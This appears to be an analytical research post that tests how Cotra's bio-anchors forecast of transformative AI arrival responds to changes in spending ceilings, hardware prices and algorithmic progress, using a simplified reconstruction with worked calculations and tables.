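The model's GDP for 2026 is about $25 trillion in 2020 dollars, and 0.007% of that is $1.8 billion. This is the same order of magnitude as the other estimates for that year, and the calculation is too rough to support a much closer comparison. Accounting for hardware from earlier years that is still running would raise the result, while accounting for buildings and warehouses would lower it.

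The conclusion holds even if the four assumptions are inexact. A run that used all of the largest buyer's 2026 hardware for an entire year would cost 0.12% of GDP, and one that used all four firms' combined purchases would cost 0.4%.

### What ceiling do these ratios imply?

Cotra's ratio compares five years of project spending, or 5% of GDP, with the cost of one training run. The ratios for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai use roughly one year of spending, so a company that trains a new flagship model every year would have 1% of GDP to divide rather than 5%. The table gives the ceiling calculated both ways.

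| Ratio of total to final run | Basis | Ceiling if the project spends 5% of GDP | Ceiling if it spends 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Cottier and colleagues, low end with staff | 2.9% | 0.59% |
| 4.4 | MiniMax | 1.1% | 0.23% |
| 5 | Cotra | 1% | 0.2% |
| 8.1 | Z.ai | 0.62% | 0.12% |
| 10.4 | OpenAI in 2024, all final runs | 0.48% | 0.10% |
| 17.9 | OpenAI's whole 2024 compute bill against GPT-4.5 | 0.28% | 0.06% |

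A ceiling near 3% requires a five-year national project that spends about 60% of its money on the run, three times the share that Cotra assumed. A ceiling near 0.1% follows from OpenAI's 2024 ratio and a developer with 1% of GDP a year for research compute. That budget would be about eight times Anthropic's entire compute bill at its third-quarter rate. On current behaviour, 0.1% is easier to defend than 3%. Cotra's 1% requires either a project that saves up for a single run, as hers does, or a company willing to spend far more than 1% of GDP a year.

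### Five cases to test

Each case starts in 2026 with the largest training run costing $1 billion in 2020 dollars. The economy grows at 3% a year, as in the original model, and spending grows at a constant rate until it reaches the ceiling.

In the first case, spending grows by a factor of 2.4 a year and reaches Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP in 2032, rather than in 2042 or 2047 as in the original schedule. Starting from $0.5 billion or $2 billion would move that date by only ten months. In the second case, spending reaches the ceiling in 2030, which requires growth by a factor of 4.1 a year. Anthropic's total compute bill has grown at close to that rate, so it has some precedent, though not for final runs. Both cases are demanding. If research compute costs ten times as much as the final run, a run costing 1% of GDP implies research compute worth 10% of GDP in the same year. Whether anyone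 could supply the chips and power is a separate question.

The third and fourth cases keep growth at 2.4 times a year and change only the ceiling, to 3% and 0.1% respectively. Spending reaches the 0.1% ceiling in 2029, compared with 2035 or 2038 on Cotra's slower path.

In the last case, the largest run stays at $1 billion indefinitely. GPT-5 is the main reason to take this case seriously, because OpenAI raised its research budget that year without training a larger flagship. If developers keep finding better uses for their money than a bigger final run, total spending could rise for years while the model's spending input stays at $1 billion.

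| Case | Growth per year | Ceiling (share of GDP) | Saturation date | Largest run in 2030 | Largest run in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's original | 1.32–1.41 times | 1% | 2042–2047 | $4–5.7 billion | $64–181 billion |
| Observed growth | 2.4 times | 1% | 2032 | $33 billion | $379 billion |
| Early saturation | 4.1 times | 1% | 2030 | $282 billion | $379 billion |
| High ceiling | 2.4 times | 3% | 2033 | $33 billion | $1.1 trillion |
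| Low ceiling | 2.4 times | 0.1% | 2029 | $28 billion | $38 billion |
| Frozen spending | none | – | – | $1 billion | $1 billion |

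## How far do the dates move when the ceiling or its date changes?

If spending reached 1% of GDP in 2030 instead of 2047, the probability of arrival by 2030 would rise from 8% to 17%, while the median arrival date would not change. If the ceiling were 0.1% of GDP instead of 1%, the probability by 2030 would stay at 8% and the median would move seven years later. These figures come from a simplified reconstruction of the model, which readers can check with a calculator and a normal distribution table.

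### The simplified reconstruction

The reconstruction keeps Cotra's six anchors, with their weights, medians, halving times and algorithmic ceilings. It also keeps her hardware trend of 4e17 FLOP per dollar in 2025, doubling every 2.5 years. It simplifies the rest in three ways.

The reconstruction gives each anchor's requirement a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve in orders of magnitude (OOM). The curve is centred on the anchor's median with a standard deviation of 2.5 OOM, so about two-thirds of the probability lies within 2.5 OOM of the median. Cotra's own curves are less regular. Her lifetime curve has a spread of about 5 OOM with a long tail towards higher requirements, and her evolution curve has a similar spread with the tail towards lower requirements. Her genome curve is narrower than those for the three horizon anchors, mainly because she treated the size of the genome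 as known. The reconstruction also leaves out her cut-off at 1e23 FLOP, but only about 0.1% of its probability lies below that level.

Algorithms improve at full speed from 2020 and stop abruptly when they reach their ceiling.

Spending starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every 2.5 years, the slower of the two published doubling times, until it reaches a cap of 1% of GDP. When Cotra reviewed Hadshar's comparison, she agreed that 2.5 years could be used as the doubling time from 2025 onwards.

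For any year Y, the probability is then a weighted sum over the six anchors:

P(Y) = sum of w × Φ( (log C(Y) + a(Y) − m) ÷ 2.5 )

Here w is the anchor's weight, C(Y) is affordable compute, a(Y) is the reduction in the requirement from better algorithms, in OOM, and m is the base-10 logarithm of the anchor's 2020 median. Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations, which spreadsheets compute with NORM.S.DIST. The 10% assigned to the case where no anchor suffices never contributes anything.

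### The calculation for 2030

Between 2025 and 2030 spending doubles twice, from $1 billion to $4 billion. Hardware also doubles twice, from 4e17 to 1.6e18 FLOP per dollar. Affordable compute is the product:

$4e9 × 1.6e18 FLOP per dollar = 6.4e27 FLOP

The budget can buy 6.4e27 FLOP, or 10^27.81. Algorithmic progress halves the short-horizon requirement every three years. Over ten years, the requirement halves 3.33 times, which lowers its median by 1.0 OOM, from 1e31 to 1e30 FLOP. That median is 2.19 OOM, or 0.88 standard deviations, above what the budget can buy, so the probability that the budget is enough is Φ(−0.88), or 19%. The short-horizon anchor has a weight of 20%, so it adds 3.8 percentage points to the total probability. The other anchors' contributions are calculated the same way.

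| Anchor | Median requirement in 2030 (log FLOP) | Budget minus median (OOM) | Share affordable | Weight | Adds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 27.14 | +0.67 | 60.5% | 5% | 3.0 |
| Short horizon | 30.00 | −2.19 | 19.0% | 20% | 3.8 |
| Genome | 32.47 | −4.67 | 3.1% | 10% | 0.3 |
| Medium horizon | 32.97 | −5.17 | 1.9% | 30% | 0.6 |
| Long horizon | 36.49 | −8.69 | 0.03% | 15% | 0.0 |
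| Evolution | 39.49 | −11.69 | 0% | 10% | 0.0 |
| Total | | | | | 7.7 |

The total rounds to 8%, and nearly seven percentage points of it come from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which together have only a quarter of the weight.

### How closely it matches the published forecast

The 2.5 OOM spread was chosen to make the reconstruction match for 2030, so the match is not evidence that the reconstruction is accurate. The later dates are a fairer test, and the reconstruction matches them less closely.

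| Output | Published | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2030 | 8% | 8% |
| Year the probability reaches 10% | 2031 | 2031 |
| Probability by 2050 | 46% | 54% |
| Median | 2052 | 2047 |
| Probability by 2100 | 78% | 82% |

The reconstruction's abrupt limits explain part of the gap. In the original, spending and algorithmic progress level off gradually as they near their maximum, so both are lower than in the reconstruction by mid-century. Replacing the sharp spending ceiling with the gradual curve described earlier lowers the 2050 probability from 54% to 50% and moves the median to 2050. A gradual slowdown in algorithmic progress would lower the 2050 probability further. The shape of the anchors' curves probably explains some of the gap too.

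The shifts between cases are more reliable than the levels. If the spread is 2 OOM instead of 2.5, the baseline for 2030 falls to 6%, and reaching the ceiling in 2030 raises it to 15%. With a spread of 3 OOM, the baseline is 9% and reaching the ceiling in 2030 raises it to 19%. The baseline rises by half from the narrowest spread to the widest, but the effect of earlier spending stays between nine and ten percentage points. A 0.1% ceiling causes a delay of about seven years with all three spreads.

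The levels are also poor forecasts because the reconstruction keeps the original requirements, and with them a mid-century median that no longer looks plausible.

### Results for eleven spending paths

The table varies spending and holds everything else at the original values. "Original growth" means $1 billion in 2025 and a doubling every 2.5 years, except in the row with a 2-year doubling. Growth of 2.4 times a year is the recent trend for final training runs. It starts from $1 billion in 2026, as do the two cases that reach their ceiling in 2030. The row with growth of 2.5 times a year assumes a $1 billion run had already happened in 2025.

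| Spending path | Probability by 2030 | Probability by 2040 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original growth, 1% ceiling (baseline) | 8% | 31% | 2047 |
| Original start, 2-year doubling, 1% ceiling | 8% | 35% | 2047 |
| Original growth, 3% ceiling | 8% | 31% | 2047 |
| Original growth, 0.1% ceiling | 8% | 29% | 2054 |
| 2.4 times a year, 1% ceiling | 12% | 38% | 2047 |
| 2.5 times a year from 2025, 1% ceiling | 14% | 38% | 2047 |
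| 1% of GDP reached in 2030 | 17% | 38% | 2047 |
| 2.4 times a year, 3% ceiling | 12% | 43% | 2044 |
| 3% of GDP reached in 2030 | 21% | 43% | 2044 |
| 2.4 times a year, 0.1% ceiling | 11% | 29% | 2054 |
| Frozen at $1 billion | 6% | 17% | 2069 |

Six of the eleven paths have a median of 2047, although their probabilities for 2030 range from 8% to 17%. 

### Why the saturation date moves the early probabilities

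The probability for 2030 depends on how fast spending grows over the next four years. If spending reaches 1% of GDP in 2030, the largest run costs $282 billion and affordable compute is 4.5e29 FLOP, which is 1.85 OOM above the baseline. More than half of the added probability comes from the short-horizon anchor, whose affordable share rises from 19% to 45%. The medium-horizon share rises only from 2% to 9%, but that anchor has a 30% weight, so the change adds another two points. The lifetime anchor adds about one point because its requirement was already more likely than not to be affordable.

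A tenfold increase in spending adds more probability when the budget is already higher, because it reaches the range where more of the anchors have most of their probability. In 2030, the first tenfold increase over the baseline adds 4.5 percentage points and the second adds 6.

Spending up to 2026 has hardly changed the forecast by itself. If the largest run costs $1 billion in 2026, a year behind the original schedule, and the cost then doubles every 2.5 years, the probability of arrival by 2030 is 7%. It reaches 12% only if spending keeps growing 2.4-fold a year until 2030. The 2026 starting value is uncertain by a factor of two, so the 12% could be anywhere from 10% to 13%.

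The early dates move too. The probability of arrival reaches 10% in 2031 on the baseline, in 2029 if spending grows 2.4-fold a year, and in 2028 if spending is on course to reach 1% of GDP in 2030.

Epoch AI's study of a national AI project offers some evidence on whether anyone could build the hardware for such a run. Epoch AI estimates that a US project with spending at the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo could complete a run of 2e29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, by the end of 2027, even after allowing for limits on electrical power. The estimate assumes ample money and political support, so it offers little evidence on whether a government would try.

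At the model's hardware prices, a 2e29 FLOP run at the end of 2027 would cost about $220 billion. The reconstruction gives a 14% probability that a run of this size would be enough to train TAI, compared with 5% for the baseline budget at that date. The early-saturation case needs a run a little over twice as large but allows about two more years to prepare it, so physical limits do not obviously rule it out on Epoch AI's estimate.

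By 2040, spending on the original path has caught up enough to narrow the gap to 0.77 OOM, less than half the gap in 2030. The largest run then costs $64 billion on the original path and $379 billion at the 1% ceiling. The gain in probability shrinks much less, from nine or ten points to seven, because the 2040 budget falls where the short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon curves are all fairly steep, and each OOM adds about nine points.

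### Why the median stays at 2047

On the baseline path, spending reaches 1% of GDP early in 2047, a few weeks before the reconstruction's median arrival date. Every path that has reached the same ceiling by then, whether in 2030 or 2046, has the same budget and therefore the same median. Money spent earlier raises the probability of an earlier arrival, but it does not add to later budgets, because the model compares the requirement with the cost of a single run in a single year.

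Those two dates are close only by coincidence. The argument requires only that the median come after the saturation date, and the published median of 2052 does.

The result is weaker if spending approaches the ceiling gradually. On the curve that slows as it nears 1% of GDP, the baseline median is 2050, when spending is still 0.45 OOM below the ceiling. If spending had reached the ceiling long before then, the median would be 2047. So moving the saturation date 17 years earlier moves the median only zero to about three years earlier, depending on how abruptly spending levels off.

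### Raising and lowering the ceiling

The level of the ceiling matters most for the median, if spending reaches it. The next table compares the original growth rate with growth of 2.4 times a year, at which spending reaches even a 10% ceiling by 2035.

| Ceiling (share of GDP) | Median with original growth | Median with 2.4 times a year | Change with 2.4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2047 | 2041 | 5.7 years earlier |
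| 3% | 2047 | 2044 | 2.8 years earlier |
| 1% | 2047 | 2047 | – |
| 0.33% | 2050 | 2050 | 3.2 years later |
| 0.1% | 2054 | 2054 | 7.0 years later |

With the original growth rate, raising the ceiling to 3% or 10% of GDP does not move the median, because spending has only just reached 1% by 2047. If spending doubles every 2 years, a 3% ceiling brings the median forward to 2045, and a higher ceiling brings it no further forward. Lowering the ceiling always reduces spending in the years around the median, because spending reaches the lower limits well before then at both growth rates.

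Fast growth removes most of this asymmetry, but a tenfold cut still delays arrival by 7.0 years, while a tenfold increase brings it forward by 5.7. The remaining difference comes from the timing of algorithmic progress. In the early 2040s, the genome, long-horizon and evolution requirements are still falling, so the gap between budget and requirement closes quickly. A larger budget removes some of those years from the wait, while a smaller one extends the wait through the years around 2050, when most of the algorithmic ceilings have been reached and only cheaper hardware and a growing economy narrow the gap.

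Lowering the ceiling still moves the median more than raising it does when the ceiling is gradual. With original growth, raising the ceiling tenfold brings the median forward by about a year and a half, from 2050 to late 2048, while cutting it tenfold delays the median by about four years.

If spending grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, the level of the ceiling hardly changes the probability of arrival by 2030, which is 11% under a ceiling of 0.1% of GDP and 12% under a ceiling of 1% or 3%. Raising the ceiling from 1% to 3% makes a difference by 2030 only if spending grows by a factor of more than 4.1 a year from 2026, because slower growth would not take it past 1% of GDP by then. The case with a 21% probability assumes that spending grows by a factor of 5.4 a year.

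Combining the 0.1% ceiling with fast spending growth raises the probability of arrival by 2030 from 8% to 11%, but lowers the probability of arrival by 2040 from 31% to 29% and delays the median by seven years. Someone who expects AI companies to increase spending quickly and then run out of money should therefore assign a higher probability than the baseline to arrival by 2030 and a lower one to arrival by 2040.

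### Converting money into years

A short rule reproduces most of the median shifts without the full calculation:

years moved = OOM of spending gained or lost ÷ OOM per year from everything else

The numerator compares the two budgets in the year of the original median. The denominator is how fast the remaining inputs close the gap between budget and requirement:

- Hardware contributes 0.120 OOM a year, from a doubling every 2.5 years.
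- Economic growth contributes 0.013 OOM a year if spending is at a ceiling tied to GDP.
- Algorithms contribute about 0.045 OOM a year in the mid-2040s and nothing after 2053.

The figure for algorithms is an average across the anchors, weighted by how much probability an extra OOM would add to each. It is low because the short- and medium-horizon requirements have already stopped falling by then.

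Take the 3% ceiling with fast growth. Tripling the budget adds 0.477 OOM, and all three contributions apply:

0.477 ÷ (0.120 + 0.013 + 0.045) = 2.7 years

The full calculation gives 2.8 years.

Frozen spending is a harder test because the change is so large. The baseline budget in 2047 is $469 billion, so staying at $1 billion loses 2.67 OOM. Spending no longer grows with the economy, and algorithms stop helping soon after 2047, which leaves hardware:

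2.67 ÷ 0.120 = 22 years

The reconstruction's median moves from 2047 to 2069, also 22 years.

The rule can also be applied to the published median of 2052. Little algorithmic progress remains by then, so a tenfold cut in the ceiling delays the median by about 1 ÷ 0.133, or 7.5 years, to about 2059. A 3% ceiling would bring it forward to 2048 or 2049 if spending had reached 3% by then. Both dates are approximate because the original's gradual limits leave some algorithmic progress for later years.

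*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* uses a different model, with two spending scenarios capped at $1 billion and $100 billion, two OOM apart. It leaves out algorithmic progress, on the argument that future improvements roughly cancel AI's present inefficiency relative to the brain. In its most favourable hardware scenario, the computation that a fixed share of GDP buys grows by a factor of 1.35 a year, or 0.13 OOM. Once spending has levelled off in both scenarios, the lower cap therefore delays any given amount of computation by about 15 years.

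In the reconstruction, with spending growing as in the original up to $100 billion, the same two limits give medians of 2069 and 2052, 17 years apart. Both models use the same hardware trend, so the small difference between their results comes from economic growth, which raises the spending limits in the simpler model but not the fixed dollar limits in the reconstruction. *Simplified bio-anchors* also includes scenarios in which hardware progress fades within decades. The denominator of the rule then shrinks towards zero, and a budget that is too small may never be enough.

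## How does spending compare with hardware and algorithmic progress?

Algorithmic progress can shift the forecast more than spending or hardware can, but only if it is both faster and allowed to go further. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, a common estimate, the reconstruction's probability of arrival by 2030 rises from 8% to 14%, but the median stays at 2047. Removing the algorithmic ceilings as well raises that probability to 30% and brings the median forward to 2033. Cheaper hardware has a smaller effect, but it changes the probabilities for 2030 and 2040 as well as the median. Cotra's correction to her hardware figure gives 12% by 2030, 40% by 2040 and a median of 2044. Spending stays on its original path in all of these cases.

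### How much computation a dollar buys

Cotra's draft assumed 4e17 FLOP per dollar in 2025. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she concluded that the 2020 figure behind it should have been nearly ten times higher. Hadshar quotes her reasons. Cotra had used Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2018, and the A100 that replaced it in late 2020 did two to three times as much work per dollar. She had used the public rental price of about $1 an hour, while large companies pay two to three times less. She had also assumed that developers use a third of a chip's peak speed, and by 2022 they were managing about half. Together these give:

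2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 ≈ 9.4

Cotra kept the growth rate, so the figure for 2025 rises by the same factor, to 3.8e18.

Prices from 2025 point to a value between the two. At the rental prices used earlier for GPT-4.5, an H100 delivers 3e17 to 7e17 FLOP per 2020 dollar, but companies that run whole data centres pay less. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* puts the full cost of one gigawatt of AI computing at $9 billion to $11 billion a year, including buildings, chips and electricity. A calculation in *My picture of the present in AI* finds that 300 megawatts, running for three months at 40% of peak speed, gives 1.3e27 FLOP. At $10 billion per gigawatt-year, those three months cost $750 million:

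1.3e27 FLOP ÷ $7.5e8 ≈ 1.7e18 FLOP per dollar

In 2020 dollars this is about 2.1e18. The figure assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than 16-bit arithmetic but about twice as fast. With 16-bit arithmetic it would be only about 1e18. The comparison is still fair, because Cotra included the switch to 8-bit among the savings she foresaw.

Chip prices support a similar figure. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 9e10 16-bit operations per second. Over a five-year life at 40% of peak speed, that comes to 5.5e18 FLOP. Judging by H100 prices, chips account for about a third of the cost of building and running a data centre, so each dollar of total spending buys roughly 2e18 FLOP.

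Hardware has also improved faster than Cotra assumed. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, so it doubles every 1.7 years instead of the 2.5 she assumed. Three years is a short period, though, and most of the gain came from buyers moving to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Growth was only about 6% a year until mid-2024.

| Hardware input | Probability by 2030 | Probability by 2040 | Median |
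|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 4e17 in 2025, doubling every 2.5 years | 8% | 31% | 2047 |
| 2e18 in 2025, original growth | 11% | 38% | 2045 |
| 3.8e18 in 2025, original growth (Cotra's correction) | 12% | 40% | 2044 |
| 4e17 in 2025, growing 49% a year | 9% | 39% | 2044 |
| 2e18 in 2025, growing 49% a year | 12% | 45% | 2042 |

The last two rows extend a three-year trend for decades, so their 2040 figures and medians deserve less trust than their 2030 figures.

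Unlike faster growth in spending, cheaper hardware moves the median, because it increases the compute a budget can buy in every year, including the years after spending saturates. Around the median, the original path adds 0.24 OOM of affordable compute a year and better algorithms add about 0.045, for a total of about 0.285. The rule for converting money into years also applies here, so Cotra's correction of 0.98 OOM moves the median by 0.98 ÷ 0.285, or 3.4 years. The full calculation gives 3.5.

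### Where the algorithmic inputs came from

Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They retrained image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each scored as well as AlexNet, the best-known model of 2012, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The computation needed had therefore halved about every 16 months, which is a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency per year.

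Cotra slowed this to a halving every 2 to 3.5 years, an efficiency gain of 1.2 to 1.4 times a year. She thought progress on a narrow benchmark would overstate progress towards TAI, as quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Large groups of researchers can work directly on an ImageNet score, but nobody could work directly on reducing the compute needed to train a transformative model, because nobody had trained one yet. Reducing that compute might also require separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She expected many readers to change the size of this adjustment, and some to reverse it.

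Hadshar quotes Cotra's reason for the limits on algorithmic progress, which is that if TAI already needs little computation, researchers should have less room to reduce it further. The tightest limits therefore apply to the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which supply nearly all of the probability for 2030.

### The same speed with and without the ceilings

The next table varies the rate of algorithmic progress, with spending and hardware at their original values. Each rate applies from 2020 onwards. Each cell gives the probability by 2030, the probability by 2040 and the median.

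| Efficiency gain per year | Ceilings kept | Ceilings removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2–1.4 times (original) | 8%, 31%, 2047 | 8%, 31%, 2045 |
| 1.7 times (ImageNet, unadjusted) | 12%, 33%, 2047 | 13%, 48%, 2040 |
| 2 times | 14%, 33%, 2047 | 17%, 60%, 2038 |
| 3 times | 14%, 33%, 2047 | 30%, 79%, 2033 |
| 6 times | 14%, 33%, 2047 | 55%, 90%, 2029 |

With the ceilings in place, any rate of algorithmic progress above about twofold a year gives the same result. By 2030, every anchor that could contribute has reached its limit, so 14% is the most that faster progress can produce. By 2040, progress at the original pace has almost reached the same limits, so faster progress only brings the same savings earlier.

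Removing the ceilings at the original speed also has little effect. It brings the median forward by two years and leaves the two probabilities unchanged, because hardly any anchor reaches its limit before 2040 at that pace. Changing both the speed and the ceilings brings the median forward by fourteen years, while the separate effects add up to about two, so the limit on total progress matters as much as the speed of progress.

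Assuming no limit is extreme, because a requirement that falls threefold a year would drop by a factor of about two million between 2020 and the 2033 median. Raising each ceiling by a factor of 100, rather than removing it, gives a 28% probability of arrival by 2030, 53% by 2040 and a median of 2039.

The original ceilings are hard to reconcile with progress at that rate. Threefold annual gains since 2020 would have used up the two OOM allowed to the lifetime and short-horizon anchors by early 2024, and the three OOM allowed to the genome and medium-horizon anchors by the spring of 2026. Either Cotra set the ceilings too low, or the measured gains overstate how much the compute needed to train TAI has fallen.

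### How fast have algorithms improved?

*The Closing Window* (2026) reports that published estimates of the yearly gain range from 3 to 60 times. Much of this spread arises because researchers measure different things.

The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who compared hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023. They estimated a gain of 2.83 times a year, or 22,000 times over the whole period. For more recent models, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 6 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates 4 to 8 times from Meta's LLaMA models, depending on the model family and the method. Its intervals are wide, and the one for LLaMA 2's capabilities runs from 1 to 10 times.

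The figure of 60 comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, which measures how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. One objection raised in discussion of it is that the results span a very wide interval and shift with choices that should matter little. For one band of capability, the estimated fall was 3.5 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3,000, even with an influential model excluded, which is better evidence that the method is unstable than that progress was so fast. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but it measures what users pay to run models, not training efficiency.

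The most serious challenge to the threefold figure comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed for training by a factor of less than ten, or less than a hundred after adding estimates from other papers. To get closer to the 22,000-fold gain, they had to extrapolate to the much larger training runs of 2023, where they could account for a 3,360-fold gain, or 2.1 times a year.

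Two changes produced 88% of that gain, measured in orders of magnitude, and both save more computation at larger scale. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older design for processing text, to the transformer, the design behind GPT-3. The other was a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training data. The measured speed of progress therefore depends on the starting point. In one example, the same series of new models improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs and not at all compared with ordinary transformers.

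For Cotra's model the right starting point is 2020, when the leading language models were already transformers. The switch from LSTMs is part of the 2020 requirement and can't lower it again. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of 352 to that switch, which leaves:

3,360 ÷ 352 ≈ 9.5

This is the gain from a 2017 transformer to a 2023 one. Over six years it comes to about 1.5 times a year, close to the 1.4 that Cotra assumed for the medium-horizon anchor. Their total is still 6.5 times smaller than the one Ho and colleagues found. If all of the missing gain came in the same six years, the rate would be 2 times a year.

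These figures may be too low for the years since 2023 because they leave out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to such models was worth a tenfold increase in training computation, though these models cost more to run. Gains that grow with scale should also be larger for a run of 1e30 FLOP than for the runs of about 1e22 FLOP they considered. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* raises the same possibility but lacks the data to test it.

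*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to training computation, which grew nearly 5,000-fold, and finds the largest efficiency gains among less capable models. It is therefore risky to apply a rate of efficiency progress measured on existing capabilities to a system that nobody has built. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models whether AI research could accelerate itself with a fixed stock of chips. He finds that learning that rate would resolve 45% of the uncertainty, against 24% for all his other inputs combined.

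A rate between 1.5 and 3 times a year seems defensible for Cotra's model. Rates in the upper half of that range put the median in the 2030s if the ceilings are removed, but leave it at 2047 if they are kept.

### Did algorithmic progress spoil the forecast?

Scott Alexander argues in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that Cotra forecast spending and hardware prices about right but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was 200%, or threefold. Effective compute, which combines the size of a training run with the efficiency of its algorithms, therefore grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6. Alexander concludes that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close.

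In the reconstruction, correcting only the speed of algorithmic progress leaves the median at 2047. Alexander's explanation works only if "algorithmic progress" includes the ceilings, which he never mentions in his essay. Correcting both the speed and the ceilings gives a median of 2033, well within the range of dates now under discussion.

The essay supports its conclusion with John Crox's update of a later model by Tom Davidson. In the update, AI automates the whole economy by about 2030. However, in Crox's write-up, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, faster growth in compute and algorithms moves the date only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift comes from a lower estimate of the computation required.

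Alexander's verdict on Cotra's spending forecast holds for the level of spending so far. But Cotra expected growth to slow after 2025, and if spending keeps growing at the recent rate of 2.4 times a year, her forecast will be much less accurate by 2030.

Alexander blames the error on the choice of ImageNet. He argues that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the savings, while plenty remained to be found in frontier AI. One reader asked whether progress on frontier AI would also slow once researchers had found the easy savings there. Alexander answered that returns might diminish for reducing the compute a given level of AI needs, but not for advancing the frontier. Cotra's model estimates the compute needed to reach one fixed level, so his answer supports having some ceiling on algorithmic savings, even if hers were too low.

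David Schneider-Joseph raised a different problem, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that machines were about 2.5 OOM less efficient than the brain, give or take one, based partly on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons had little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. If so, 2020 is a partly arbitrary starting date for algorithmic progress. A ten-year error in that date changes the requirement by 0.9 to 1.5 OOM at Cotra's rates of progress. The objection is more serious at the corrected rate of threefold a year, where the same error changes the requirement by 4.8 OOM.

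Other replies doubted that any single input was to blame. One suggested that social pressure had favoured a respectable date, and that Cotra would have adjusted something else if the algorithmic rate had been faster. Alexander replied that she had little room for this because only one suitable study existed, and that rounding its result towards faster progress would still have given far too late a date. The reconstruction supports him if the spending ceilings are kept, since it gives 2047 even with the unadjusted ImageNet rate. Without the ceilings it gives 2040, which was Cotra's personal median in 2022.

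Another forecaster recalled that entering his own values in Cotra's spreadsheet gave a median of about 2030. A critic took this as a sign that users choose the date first and the inputs afterwards. The forecaster answered that working with the model had changed his mind. The reconstruction doesn't show who is right, but it does show how much a user can change the date. Raising the algorithmic rate from 2 to 3 times a year and lifting the ceilings, both within the range of current debate, move the date most of the way from 2047 to 2030.

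### Ranking the inputs

The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time from Cotra's forecast to the value that recent evidence supports. The brackets show how each change ranks for each output. Nobody has measured a limit to algorithmic progress, and the 0.1% spending ceiling is inferred from OpenAI's spending in 2024, so the values for these two inputs are not observations.

| Input | Forecast | Changed to | By 2030 | By 2040 | Median |
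|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | – | 8% | 31% | 2047 |
| Algorithmic speed and ceilings | 1.2–1.4 times a year, up to 2–5 OOM | 3 times a year, no limit | 30% (1) | 79% (1) | 2033 (1) |
| Algorithmic speed only | 1.2–1.4 times a year | 3 times a year | 14% (2) | 33% (4=) | 2047 (5=) |
| Hardware | 4e17 in 2025, growing 32% a year | 2e18, growing 49% a year | 12% (3=) | 45% (2) | 2042 (3) |
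| Spending path | $1 billion in 2025, growing 1.3 times a year | $1 billion in 2026, growing 2.4 times a year | 12% (3=) | 38% (3) | 2047 (5=) |
| Spending ceiling | 1% of GDP | 0.1% of GDP | 8% (5=) | 29% (4=) | 2054 (2) |
| Algorithmic ceilings only | 2–5 OOM | No limit | 8% (5=) | 31% (6) | 2045 (4) |

Hardware's ranks would not change if Cotra's 2022 correction for hardware were used instead. Spending's rank in 2030 is less certain. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. At that rate, the probability by 2030 would be between 15% and 16%, and spending would overtake algorithmic speed on its own. The 2040 figure and the median would not change, because spending would still reach the 1% ceiling.

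Ranking the three factors by equal percentage changes would give a different result. If spending, hardware or algorithms alone improved 50% faster than Cotra assumed, that factor's doubling or halving time would shorten by a third. The probability by 2030 would rise to 9% with faster spending growth, 9% with faster hardware progress and 10% with faster algorithmic progress. Spending and hardware tie because the model multiplies them together and gives both the same doubling time. Algorithms come out slightly ahead because their progress starts in 2020, five years before the other two. By 2040, the probability would be 40% for hardware, 38% for spending and 33% for algorithms, since only hardware hasn't reached a limit by then.

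Measured in OOM a year, hardware has improved about 1.4 times as fast as Cotra assumed, and spending has grown about three times as fast. Algorithmic gains of threefold a year would be three to five and a half times as fast as she assumed, depending on the anchor. Because these gaps differ so much in size, changing each input by the same amount can show which inputs the formula is most sensitive to, but not which forecast errors changed its result most.

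## What have published tests of the inputs found?

In the largest published test of the model's inputs, the Forecasting Research Institute replaced Cotra's spending, hardware and algorithmic figures with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. The median arrival date moved from 2052 to about 2090, mainly because the forecasters expected spending on training runs to grow very slowly. Within two years, actual spending was about ten times what they forecast. People who reran the model with spending at or somewhat below Cotra's level got medians between 2032 and 2055. None of these tests shows the effect of changing only the 1% ceiling.

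### The tournament's inputs

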